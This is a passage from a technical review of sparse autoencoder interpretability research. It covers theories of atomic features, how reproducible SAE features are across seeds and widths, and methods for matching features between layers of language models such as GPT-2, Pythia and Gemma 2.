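*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg published in 2026, argues that canonical features do exist and that SAEs find more of them as they grow. The theory begins with the assumption that every activation is exactly a sum of a few fixed directions, called atoms:

$$h(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}z_i(x)\,a_i$$

On any input, at most *K* of the coefficients *zᵢ* are positive and the rest are zero. The atoms must also be far enough from linear dependence that no two sets of *K* atoms can produce the same activation. This condition fails in the earlier example, where (3, 4) equals both 3*d₁* + 4*d₂* and 5*d₃*, because two features may be active in a space of only two dimensions.

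If the inputs also vary enough for every combination of *K* atoms, the atoms are the only efficient description. No other dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2*K* of them on some inputs.

A real SAE has fewer features than there are atoms and doesn't reconstruct perfectly. The main theorem, the "recovery principle", covers this case. Number the atoms from most to least frequent, and let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active. An SAE of width *m* recovers atom *i* if

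$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_j$$

The right-hand side is the combined frequency of all atoms after the *m*th, times a constant that depends on neither *m* nor *M*. The theorem also assumes that the SAE has the right sparsity *K*, that its reconstruction error is within a fixed factor of the best possible, and that no atom occurs only when another does. A wider SAE leaves fewer atoms in the sum, so it recovers atoms further down the list and keeps those that narrower SAEs found.

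The guarantee is weak because, if frequencies fall as 1/*i*², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only like √*m*. Making a dictionary 32 times as wide therefore guarantees only 5.7 times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of atoms than this guarantees.

Another theorem allows a parent atom that is active whenever one of its two children is. A wide enough SAE then has features that fire on the same inputs as the parent and each child, but their directions can vary. One can subtract some of the parent's direction from a child's, and raise the parent's coefficient to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or the firing sets. Comparing features by decoder cosine could therefore miss a match that comparing their firing sets would find.

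### Testing the atomic theory

The theory predicts that features of small SAEs persist in larger ones, that SAEs trained on different data share features, and that wide SAEs contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with TopK SAEs on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072, and *k* rising from 32 to 128, on about 90 million vectors per model. They counted a direction as persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every wider SAE.

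| Width | Wider SAEs to match | Persistent, Gemini model | Persistent, Nemotron model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59% | 51% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 73% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48% | 39% |

The 73% is high, given that only 87% of the Gemini SAE's directions recurred at the same width with a different seed. The share is lowest at a width of 32,768, even though those features had to match in only two SAEs. The number of persistent features still grew, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini.

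However, a feature's direction can persist even when the feature splits. The parent in the four-child example would count as persistent, because one child has a cosine of 0.71 with it. Activation correlation is a better check, since an equal four-way split scores only about 0.5. By that measure, 60% of the Gemini features at a width of 4,096 kept a counterpart that fired in a similar pattern, as did 66% of the Nemotron features.

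In the second experiment (described in the section on matching), pairs of SAEs trained on five collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Pairs of PCA dictionaries shared at most 15% of their directions, and usually about 1%, so similar data alone doesn't make every method find the same directions. But the baseline doesn't rule out that SAEs agree because they share a training method. The largest collection also contains the other four.

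For the third prediction, the researchers looked for single features that detect known categories in three hierarchies: first letters and two-letter beginnings of words, continents and countries of cities, and groups of species. Average detection was best at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of each hierarchy, including the broadest. If features only became more specific with width, detection of the broad categories should have worsened.

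Some parent features disappeared at medium widths and then came back. The table follows the Gemini feature for words starting with "a" and shows the share of words with each beginning that it fired on.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words, and their directions included part of the parent's. The "a" feature's direction was still mostly the parent's, so this is absorption as defined above. At a width of 131,072, the separate features remained, but the "a" feature fired on nearly all the words again.

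Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three atoms: pet, cat and dog. At the first stage, an SAE has one feature for the family and learns a blend of all three atoms that fires on every pet. At the second, it has two features and learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no feature fires on both animals. At the third, it has three features and can learn the atoms themselves. If the atoms are perpendicular and cats and dogs are equally common, the blend has a cosine of 0.87 with each second-stage feature and 0.82 with the final pet feature, while each second-stage feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the final pet feature. Matching with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore find a match between any two stages and hide the disappearance of the general pet feature at the second stage.

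### How well the premises hold

The theory depends on the right sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested SAEs on artificial data with an average of 11 true features active. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many of the SAE's features were correct, but others were mixtures of true features. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected every feature.

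The parent may disappear mainly because of sparsity. The SAE of width 2,048 had *k* = 32, and the one of width 131,072 had *k* = 128. When Peng and colleagues raised *k* to 128 in the narrower SAEs too, the dip at medium widths disappeared, and they suggest that too small a *k* may be the primary cause of splitting. But at a width of 4,096, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the share of persistent directions from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron.

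Sparsity could also explain some of the evidence against canonical features. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew 128-fold. If the atomic theory is right, these SAEs have a strong incentive to learn compounds. The parts that a meta-SAE finds in the "Einstein" feature could then be closer to the atoms than the feature itself.

It is harder to test whether activations are exact sums of a few atoms. On artificial data that meet this assumption, 92% to 99% of features persisted, as measured by activation correlation, when *k* was right, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8, compared with 60% and 66% for real embeddings. The gap could come from a wrong *k*, imperfect training or structure that the theory leaves out. The theory also requires every combination of atoms to occur, which is doubtful for language because many concepts never appear together.

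All the SAEs for real models in this study worked on embeddings of whole texts, whereas most of the evidence for compounds and absorption comes from the residual streams of language models, which have a separate vector for each token. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next test.

### What evidence would decide

Both views accept that small SAEs miss features and that many learned features are compounds. They disagree mainly about what larger dictionaries would contain. Under the atomic theory, the compounds should split into parts at a sufficient width and *k*, and those parts should then stay the same as dictionaries grow. If there are no canonical units, larger dictionaries should keep dividing the same activations in new ways.

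A fair test needs a way of choosing *k* that doesn't use the persistence scores. Otherwise a supporter of the theory could blame every failed match on the wrong sparsity. One option is to choose the *k* that makes decoder directions closest to perpendicular, since compounds with a common part have similar directions. In the Gemini SAEs, the median cosine between features for "a" and features for two-letter beginnings that start with "a" fell from 0.14 at a width of 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072. But *k* also doubled, so this doesn't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

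With *k* chosen in this way, researchers could train residual-stream SAEs over a large range of widths and track how the features' directions and firing sets change. If the features are atoms, meta-SAEs trained on the largest dictionaries should find few shared parts. The first-letter task is a particularly clear test, because *A is for Absorption* found more absorption at 65,000 features than at 16,000. The atomic theory predicts that absorption falls in still wider SAEs with a suitable L0, and that the "starts with S" feature fires on "short" again.

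## Agreement between training runs that differ only in seed

If an SAE's features are properties of the language model, retraining the SAE from new random weights should produce the same features. Three studies have tested this with many runs. In all three, a large share of features recurs and a sizeable share does not, but their results differ on which kind of SAE is more reproducible.

### Nine runs on Pythia-160M

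Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs of width 32,768 on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. Their strict rule counts a feature as shared if it has the same partner by encoder and by decoder, with both cosine similarities at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their features under this rule. After training seven more SAEs, they found that on average about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

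That is far more than the roughly 1% (0.58⁸) that would be missing from all eight other runs if every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each. So some features recur reliably and others hardly ever do. Eight comparisons are too few to tell whether the latter recur rarely or never, because a feature that recurs in a tenth of runs still has a 43% chance of being absent from all eight. The share of features unique to one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

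In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs of width 131,072 shared only 30% of their features. Both the model and the width differ from the Pythia experiment, so either or both could explain the lower figure. On Pythia, wider dictionaries and TopK SAEs with a larger *k* agreed less, while longer training raised agreement. Paulo and Belrose take the effect of *k* as a sign that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement, because a larger *k* usually reduces absorption and so should have raised agreement.

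Many orphans are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. The Hungarian algorithm matched it to a feature with a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Features that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average, but a single run evidently misses many features that a researcher would find meaningful.

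### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs of width 16,384 on layer 7 of GPT-2, with *k* = 64 and a billion tokens each. On average, a feature had a match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. A large group recurred in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none. As before, a feature is stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

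| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
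| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several values of *k* at once. Among the ordinary TopK SAEs, a larger *k* improves reconstruction but makes the features less stable, consistent with Paulo and Belrose's result. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because the paper's comparison across models gives different figures (8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable) for what looks like the same TopK setting with *k* = 64, and the paper doesn't explain why.

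In that wider comparison, the share of unstable features depended heavily on the SAE's layer. In GPT-2, 21.9% of features were unstable at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10. The effect of width was less regular than in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

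Unstable features mostly respond to spelling. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Removing unstable features also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

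### High averages for TopK

Song and colleagues concluded more hopefully that high consistency can be achieved with the right design. They trained seven kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens, with width 16,384 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and width 65,536 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each kind, they tried six sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The scores are averages over three seeds for Pythia and two for Gemma.

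| SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A Gated SAE uses separate computations for whether a feature fires and how strongly. During training, P-Anneal gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to a count of active features. All the scores are far above chance, which is about 0.14 for Pythia and 0.09 for Gemma.

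A PW-MCC of 0.82 is compatible with a match rate of 42%, because PW-MCC is an average cosine and the match rate counts only pairs that pass a strict double test. The SAEs also differ in width, *k* and the part of the network they were trained on. The ranking of designs is harder to reconcile.

### Why ReLU leads in two studies and trails in the third

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at a similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. Song and colleagues, however, found the least agreement between ReLU SAEs on both models they tested.

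| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for this comparison | GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B |
| Measure | Match rate, encoder and decoder | Recurrence across runs, decoder | Average cosine, decoder |
| Sparsity | Similar for both designs | Similar for both designs | Whatever gave the highest PW-MCC |
| Training tokens | 8 billion in the main experiment | 1 billion | 0.5 billion |
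| More reproducible | ReLU | ReLU | TopK |

The choice of measure probably isn't the explanation. ReLU led at every threshold that Gerasimov and colleagues tried on GPT-2, so a mean cosine would probably have favoured it too.

Poor reconstruction doesn't explain ReLU's stability lead on GPT-2 either, although ReLU SAEs reconstruct less well at the same L0. In Gerasimov and colleagues' table, the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with *k* = 32 explain almost the same variance (0.856 and 0.862), but 76% of the ReLU features are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK features. JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 and TopK at *k* = 80 both explain 0.902, and JumpReLU is more stable. Song and colleagues report no reconstruction scores for their chosen settings, so their results don't allow the same comparison.

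Rare and dead features are the most likely cause of ReLU's low scores in Song and colleagues' study. They found more of these features in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs, and the cosines of the matched ReLU pairs had a peak near zero. If the ReLU features that trained properly matched as well as TopK features, at 0.82, and the rest matched only at the chance level of 0.14, about half of the dictionary would have to be in the second group to produce the average of 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs can have had hardly any such features, because dead features with independent random directions would count as unstable, and only 0.3% of their ReLU features were unstable. The explanation fits both results, but it remains a conjecture until someone recalculates the PW-MCC without the rare features.

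Sparsity may also contribute. Song and colleagues don't give the L0 of their ReLU SAEs, but Ghosh and colleagues used the same training library and penalties on the same layer of Gemma, with 16,384 features. Their ReLU SAEs had about 1,290 active features per token at a penalty of 0.012 and 914 at 0.015. If that trend continued, about 300 would be active at 0.03, the penalty that Song and colleagues chose for Gemma, compared with 80 for their TopK SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were also less stable when more features were active. However, Song and colleagues' Gemma SAEs scored lower at penalties of 0.04 and 0.06 than at 0.03, so more sparsity did not always help.

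Selecting settings by PW-MCC gave each design its best score within the range tried, so the comparison between designs is fair only if the ranges are equally good. On Pythia, the best settings for TopK (*k* = 20) and ReLU (a penalty of 0.06) were the sparsest tried, so either design might have scored higher at a sparser setting.

The shorter training is another possible explanation that hasn't been tested. Some of Song and colleagues' scores were still rising when training ended. But ReLU SAEs don't always do worse after short training. At a threshold of 0.7, Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs trained on at most 50 million tokens shared more features with their 500-million-token reference than BatchTopK SAEs did.

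The choice of model could matter too, since the two studies with results favouring ReLU compared the designs on GPT-2, which Song and colleagues did not use. Comparing both designs on one model, at the same L0 and scoring only live features, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

### A theorem about unique dictionaries

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement from TopK SAEs. As in the atomic theory, sparsity can make the description of an activation unique even when there are more features than dimensions. Write *A* for the matrix of decoder directions, and *f* and *f′* for two lists of coefficients with at most *k* nonzero entries. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if

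$$Af=Af'\quad\text{implies}\quad f=f'$$

This is the same as requiring every set of 2*k* directions to be linearly independent. The dictionary in the earlier (3, 4) example meets the condition for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2.

The theorem, which Song and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Hillar and Sommer, concerns two dictionaries of width *F* that both meet the condition. There is a particular collection of

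$$n=k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

sparse coefficient lists with the following property. If both dictionaries reproduce exactly the activations built from this collection, using at most *k* features each time, they must be the same dictionary. Only the order of the features and the lengths and signs of their directions can differ.

For an SAE, this means that each activation must use at most *k* features, the reconstruction error must be zero or close to it, the data must contain the special collection, and the dictionary must meet the spark condition. Nobody can check the spark condition directly for thousands of features, but Song and colleagues prove that it holds if the SAE passes a "round trip" test: decoding any list of at most *k* coefficients and then encoding the resulting activation must return the original list. If some 2*k* directions were linearly dependent, one could split the dependence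 into two different lists that decode to the same activation. The encoder gives only one output for that activation, so it couldn't return both lists.

The paper tests the prediction on artificial activations with 8 dimensions, made from 16 true directions with three active at a time. TopK SAEs of width 16 recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, and ReLU SAEs with 0.63. The test put ReLU SAEs at a disadvantage, because the true coefficients came from a normal distribution and about half were negative, while a ReLU feature can only add its direction. Representing each true direction would take two opposite features, and the SAE had only 16 features in total. Sixteen random directions in 8 dimensions would also score roughly 0.63. The TopK result supports the theorem, but the gap between TopK and ReLU is weak evidence about activations whose true coefficients are all positive.

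### How far the premises hold in language models

TopK meets the first requirement by construction. However, the encoder in Song and colleagues' proof may return negative coefficients, and an ordinary TopK SAE with a ReLU does not.

The theorem's second requirement, a reconstruction error of zero, is not close to being met. Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs left 10% to 14% of the variance unexplained, and those that Li trained on two layers of Pythia-70M left 11% and 16%. A smaller error didn't bring more agreement either, so it doesn't explain why sparse TopK SAEs agree. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised *k* from 32 to 80, the unexplained variance fell by almost a third, but the share of unstable features more than doubled. Song and colleagues got the best PW-MCC on Pythia with a *k* of 20, the smallest they tried and therefore the one with the largest reconstruction error.

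The encoder in the proof also can't achieve an exact round trip. It compares the activation with each direction and keeps the *k* strongest responses. Suppose *k* = 2 and the decoder receives coefficients of 1 on feature 1 and 0.05 on feature 2, which are perpendicular. A third feature is perpendicular to feature 2 and has a cosine of 0.1 with feature 1. The encoder's responses for features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.05 and 0.1, so it selects features 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. In a dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, nearly every feature has neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.1. It would be more reasonable to require an approximate round trip for the coefficients that occur in practice, which researchers could measure. But the theorem doesn't establish how similar two dictionaries must be when its premises hold only approximately.

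The data requirement is the furthest from reality. For *F* = 16,384 and *k* = 20, the collection has about 10¹³³ members, compared with 500 million training tokens. A collection that large is sufficient but not necessary, since the artificial test has a corresponding number of 940,800 and TopK succeeded with 50,000 examples. But the collection must also contain combinations of features that may never occur together in text. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can verify this premise on real activations, and they treat a high PW-MCC on those activations as empirical evidence of consistency, not a guarantee.

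Even a unique best dictionary would make runs agree only if training found it. In a related theorem about SAEs trained on different amounts of data, Ghosh and colleagues assume separately that the best dictionary is unique and that training approaches it. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to a failure of the second assumption, since the SAE loss has many local minima and different starting weights can lead to different ones. The earlier theorem makes it plausible that a dictionary with more features than dimensions could be unique, but it can't be used to predict whether two real runs will score 0.5 or 0.8.

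### Different features in a shared subspace

When a feature fails to recur, the second SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the latter is common.

They first used the effective rank to measure how many dimensions the unstable features occupy. The effective rank equals *m* if a set of directions spreads evenly over *m* dimensions, and is lower if some dimensions dominate. In samples of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of about 500 out of 768, and stable features about 620. They then found the leading dimensions of the unstable features in one run and used them to approximate the unstable features of another. The fit was nearly as good as with the second run's own leading dimensions.

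A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run did almost as well on other runs. Its F1 score was about 0.73 for features that recurred in no other run. If a tenth of features were unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score under 0.2. Unstable features therefore lie in a recognisable region that is similar from run to run.

The region is large, however. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would capture 65% of the squared length of any direction in a 768-dimensional space, so agreement between subspaces of that size means little. Agreement between the few leading dimensions is more informative. But every run trains on the same activations, which vary more in some dimensions than in others, and this alone could put poorly determined features in the same region. Comparing the features with random directions that have the activations'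 covariance would show how much of the agreement this doesn't explain.

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations to show that a shared subspace can produce unstable features. The activations had 32 dimensions and were made from 100 true directions, of which 20 lay in one plane and the other 80 were ordinary. Each activation was the sum of eight directions chosen at random, so an average of 1.6 of them came from the plane.

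The part of an activation that lies in the plane has only two coordinates, however many of the 20 directions contributed to it. Three features at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reproduce any such part with nonnegative coefficients and at most two features active at a time, and so can three features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature in the first set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, no features match between the two sets, even though both sets span the same plane.

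TopK SAEs trained on these activations broadly matched this prediction. Features for the 80 ordinary directions recurred in almost every run, while features for the 20 directions in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. These unstable features spanned subspaces that were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25% recurrence, though. If two runs each had three evenly spaced features in the plane and the angle between the two sets were random, the features would match 76% of the time at a threshold of 0.7. With four or more evenly spaced features, they would always match. The lower observed rate suggests that many of the learned features also pointed partly out of the plane, or that the SAEs had very few features in it.

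The model has other limits. A plane within 32 dimensions is a much tighter space than 500 dimensions within 768, and the researchers constructed the crowded plane themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues say the experiment shows a possible mechanism and does not prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way. They also recovered some of the 20 directions by taking examples with one active unstable feature, adding the reconstruction error to that feature's direction, and clustering the results. But this requires knowing how many directions to look for, and retraining the encoder around the recovered directions didn't improve explained variance.

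Li's study of attribution graphs offers a different kind of support for the idea that SAEs recombine features. Li trained TopK SAEs from six seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, then tried to rewrite each direction of one SAE as a sparse combination of another's directions. A single partner was enough for only 20% of decoder directions. Li then used the combinations to translate a graph of effects between the two layers from one seed's features to another's. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no effects, the combinations scored 0.57, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching. Some gain is expected because combinations have more freedom than single partners, but random combinations of the same sparsity did worse for every pair of runs. Much of what appears different under one-to-one matching is therefore present in the other SAE, spread over several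 features.

### More data and longer training

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training of their main TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features was still growing at 10 billion tokens, but ever more slowly. Longer training therefore seems unlikely to eliminate unstable features for this SAE design on this layer.

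Ghosh and colleagues (October 2026) studied smaller amounts of data, using random samples of activations. The table shows how well the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B matched their 500-million-token references. "Shared" features pass the strict rule, and "same partner" features pass the same rule without its cosine threshold.

| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
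|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction needed much less data. In one ReLU SAE of width 16,384, the reconstruction preserved 99.3% of the model's next-token performance after training on 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million.

In two of the paper's three examples of matched features, the feature has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent, so the runs almost certainly shared them, and the match rates may be higher than they would be between runs with different seeds. The paper also states that each sampled activation is used only once and that the number of training steps is the same for every amount of data. These statements can't both be true if the batch size is fixed, so the improvement could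 come from more varied data, more updates or both.

Starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee agreement either. Li trained two more SAEs per layer from the same initial weights, but with the training data in a different order for each. Between SAEs with different seeds, the translated graph scored 0.85 for the features active in the first SAE when it could use every feature of the second, and 0.47 when it could use only the second SAE's active features, a drop of 0.38. The drop was only slightly smaller, 0.34, for the pair with the same initial weights. In both cases, adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the TopK cut-off recovered about three quarters of the drop. Changing the order of the data is thus enough to change which of several nearly equal features are active.

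### Ways to make runs agree

The most direct remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of up to 96 runs and discarded near-duplicates. They initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 features that recurred most often and trained it on about 2 million more tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the features that recurred least did worse than one trained from random weights for the same time.

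The new dictionary's stability is unsurprising, since its features were chosen because they recur. The useful finding is that performance suffered so little. Accuracy at detecting concepts with a single feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and the average explanation score from 0.818 to 0.850, although scores on two tests of targeted interventions fell slightly (from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090). A modest number of source runs was enough, but that still multiplies the compute needed for training. During the extra training, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction a little.

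Other methods change how a single SAE trains. In Gerasimov and colleagues' table, HierarchicalTopK cut the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. They also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, which can reduce instability but made reconstruction much worse. Wang, Quach and colleagues impose an order on the features by requiring progressively larger initial groups of features to reconstruct the activation alone, and report better consistency. However, in Song and colleagues' comparison, Matryoshka SAEs, which also reconstruct from nested parts of the dictionary, scored well below plain BatchTopK on both models.

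Mutual feature regularisation, from Marks, Paren and colleagues, trains several SAEs together and rewards them for learning similar features. This may produce better dictionaries, but because the SAEs are trained to agree, their agreement can't be used as evidence that the features belong to the language model. Comparing these SAEs with one trained separately would avoid the problem.

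## Comparing features across layers

Two SAEs for the same layer describe the same activations, so any difference between their features must come from the SAEs. When the SAEs are for different layers, the model may also have changed the features between those layers. Distinguishing these two causes is the main difficulty in tracing features through a model.

### A shared space that drifts

Layers of one model have an advantage that separate models lack, because they all write to the same residual stream. If *a* and *m* are the updates from a layer's attention block and MLP, then

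$$h^{(t+1)}=h^{(t)}+a^{(t+1)}+m^{(t+1)}$$

If the residual stream contains 4*d* and neither the attention update nor the MLP update has a component along *d*, the next layer's stream also contains exactly 4*d*. A direction keeps its meaning unless a layer changes it, so it makes sense to compare decoder directions from neighbouring layers.

However, the scale of the stream changes between layers. If the updates add a vector of length 4 perpendicular to *d*, a stream that was 4*d* grows in length from 4 to 5.7. Each block normalises the stream before reading it, so the 4*d* component shrinks to 71% of its former size after normalisation. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) found in *Mechanistic Permutability* that activations in Gemma 2 get longer with depth, and that the learned thresholds of the SAEs rise with them.

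In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) point out that features in early layers often respond to properties of a word, such as its first letters, while those in later layers tend to be more abstract. Balcells and colleagues tried comparing GPT-2 features by the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors, but dropped the method after unpromising early results, partly because the organisation of the residual stream might shift over several layers.

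| Activations compared | Common axes? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, neighbouring layers | Yes | Decoder cosine or activations |
| Residual stream, distant layers | Yes, but the content has changed | Activations; cosine is a weak guide |
| MLP output and the residual stream it feeds | Yes | Decoder cosine or activations |
| MLP outputs of two layers | Yes, but neither contains the other | Activations |
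| Attention values before their output matrix, and the residual stream | No | Activations only |

The last row applies to Gemma Scope, whose attention SAEs for Gemma 2 2B work on vectors of 2,048 numbers, while residual stream vectors have 2,304.

### SAE Match

Balagansky and colleagues' method, SAE Match, compares the SAEs' weights without using any text. It first folds each feature's threshold θ into the weights by dividing the encoder row and bias by θ and multiplying the decoder column *d* by θ. This changes the threshold to 1 and leaves the SAE's output the same. A JumpReLU feature never fires with a coefficient below its threshold, so the folded column θ*d* is the smallest contribution the feature can make to the reconstruction when it fires.

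The next step finds the one-to-one pairing *P* with the smallest total squared distance. For the decoder columns, this means minimising

$$\sum_i\|\theta_i a_i-\theta'_{P(i)}b_{P(i)}\|^2=\text{constant}-2\sum_i\theta_i\,\theta'_{P(i)}\cos(a_i,b_{P(i)})$$

The constant is the sum of all the squared lengths, which is the same for every pairing. Without folding, every column has length one, so the method reduces to Hungarian matching on decoder cosines. Folding weights each cosine by the product of the two thresholds.

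The weighting can change which features are matched. Suppose features A1 and A2 have thresholds of 10 and 1, and B1 and B2 have thresholds of 12 and 1. The cosines are 0.60 for A1–B1, 0.55 for A2–B2, and 0.70 for both A1–B2 and A2–B1. Unfolded matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because those cosines are higher. Folded matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because their weighted total is 72.6 against 15.4. This is sensible if features keep their relative strength from layer to layer, but it can match features whose directions are less similar.

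Balagansky and colleagues matched features using encoder and decoder weights together. Between layers 19 and 20, decoder weights alone did about as well, and encoder weights alone did poorly. Folding lowered the squared distance measured on folded weights, but this is expected because folded matching minimises that distance. A language model that compared the features' written descriptions also rated more pairs as similar after folding, which is better evidence that folding helps.

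Almost no pairs in the first layers had the same meaning by this test, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues blame this mainly on uneven sparsity. The SAEs for layers 0 to 4 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125, and choosing SAEs with more similar values improved the results. But L0 stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, so uneven sparsity can't explain why matching remained poor between layers 5 and 10. They also suggest that early features mix several meanings and are hard to describe.

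One can compare distant layers by chaining matches between adjacent ones. If feature 12 in layer 10 matches feature 40 in layer 11, which matches feature 7 in layer 12, then feature 12 is paired with feature 7. Errors accumulate, so if each step is independently right 90% of the time, a chain of five steps is right 59% of the time. One-to-one matching also gives every feature a partner, so when a feature disappears, its chain continues through an unrelated one. Balagansky and colleagues found that chains worked for nearby layers but then diverged from direct matches. From layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity of meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

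### Predicting the next layer

If the matches are right, it should be possible to use them to skip a layer. Balagansky and colleagues encoded the activation at layer *t*, moved each coefficient to the matched feature of layer *t* + 1, and decoded with that layer's directions. They then replaced the real activation at layer *t* + 1 with the result. From layer 10 onwards, this only slightly reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token.

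The most informative baseline uses no matching. It reconstructs the activation at layer *t* with that layer's SAE and passes the result on as if layer *t* + 1 had done nothing. Folded matching only equalled this baseline in the later layers and did worse in the early ones. The small drop in performance from skipping a layer therefore shows mostly that neighbouring activations are similar. The matched directions do little harm, but they don't capture what the skipped layer adds.

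Sparsity affected this test as well. Balagansky and colleagues repeated it on layers 20 and 21 with five SAEs of different sparsity per layer. The variance explained by the matched features peaked at an L0 of about 70. With fewer active features, the SAEs reconstruct too little, and with more than 100, more features can be matched incorrectly. The methods without matching had no such peak. A weak match between two layers can therefore result from the choice of SAE, even when the L0 values are equal.

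### Features that pass through, appear and combine

Balcells and colleagues compared features by their activations instead of their weights. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 and 12 residual-stream SAEs with 24,576 features each, and scored all roughly 6 billion pairs of features in neighbouring layers.

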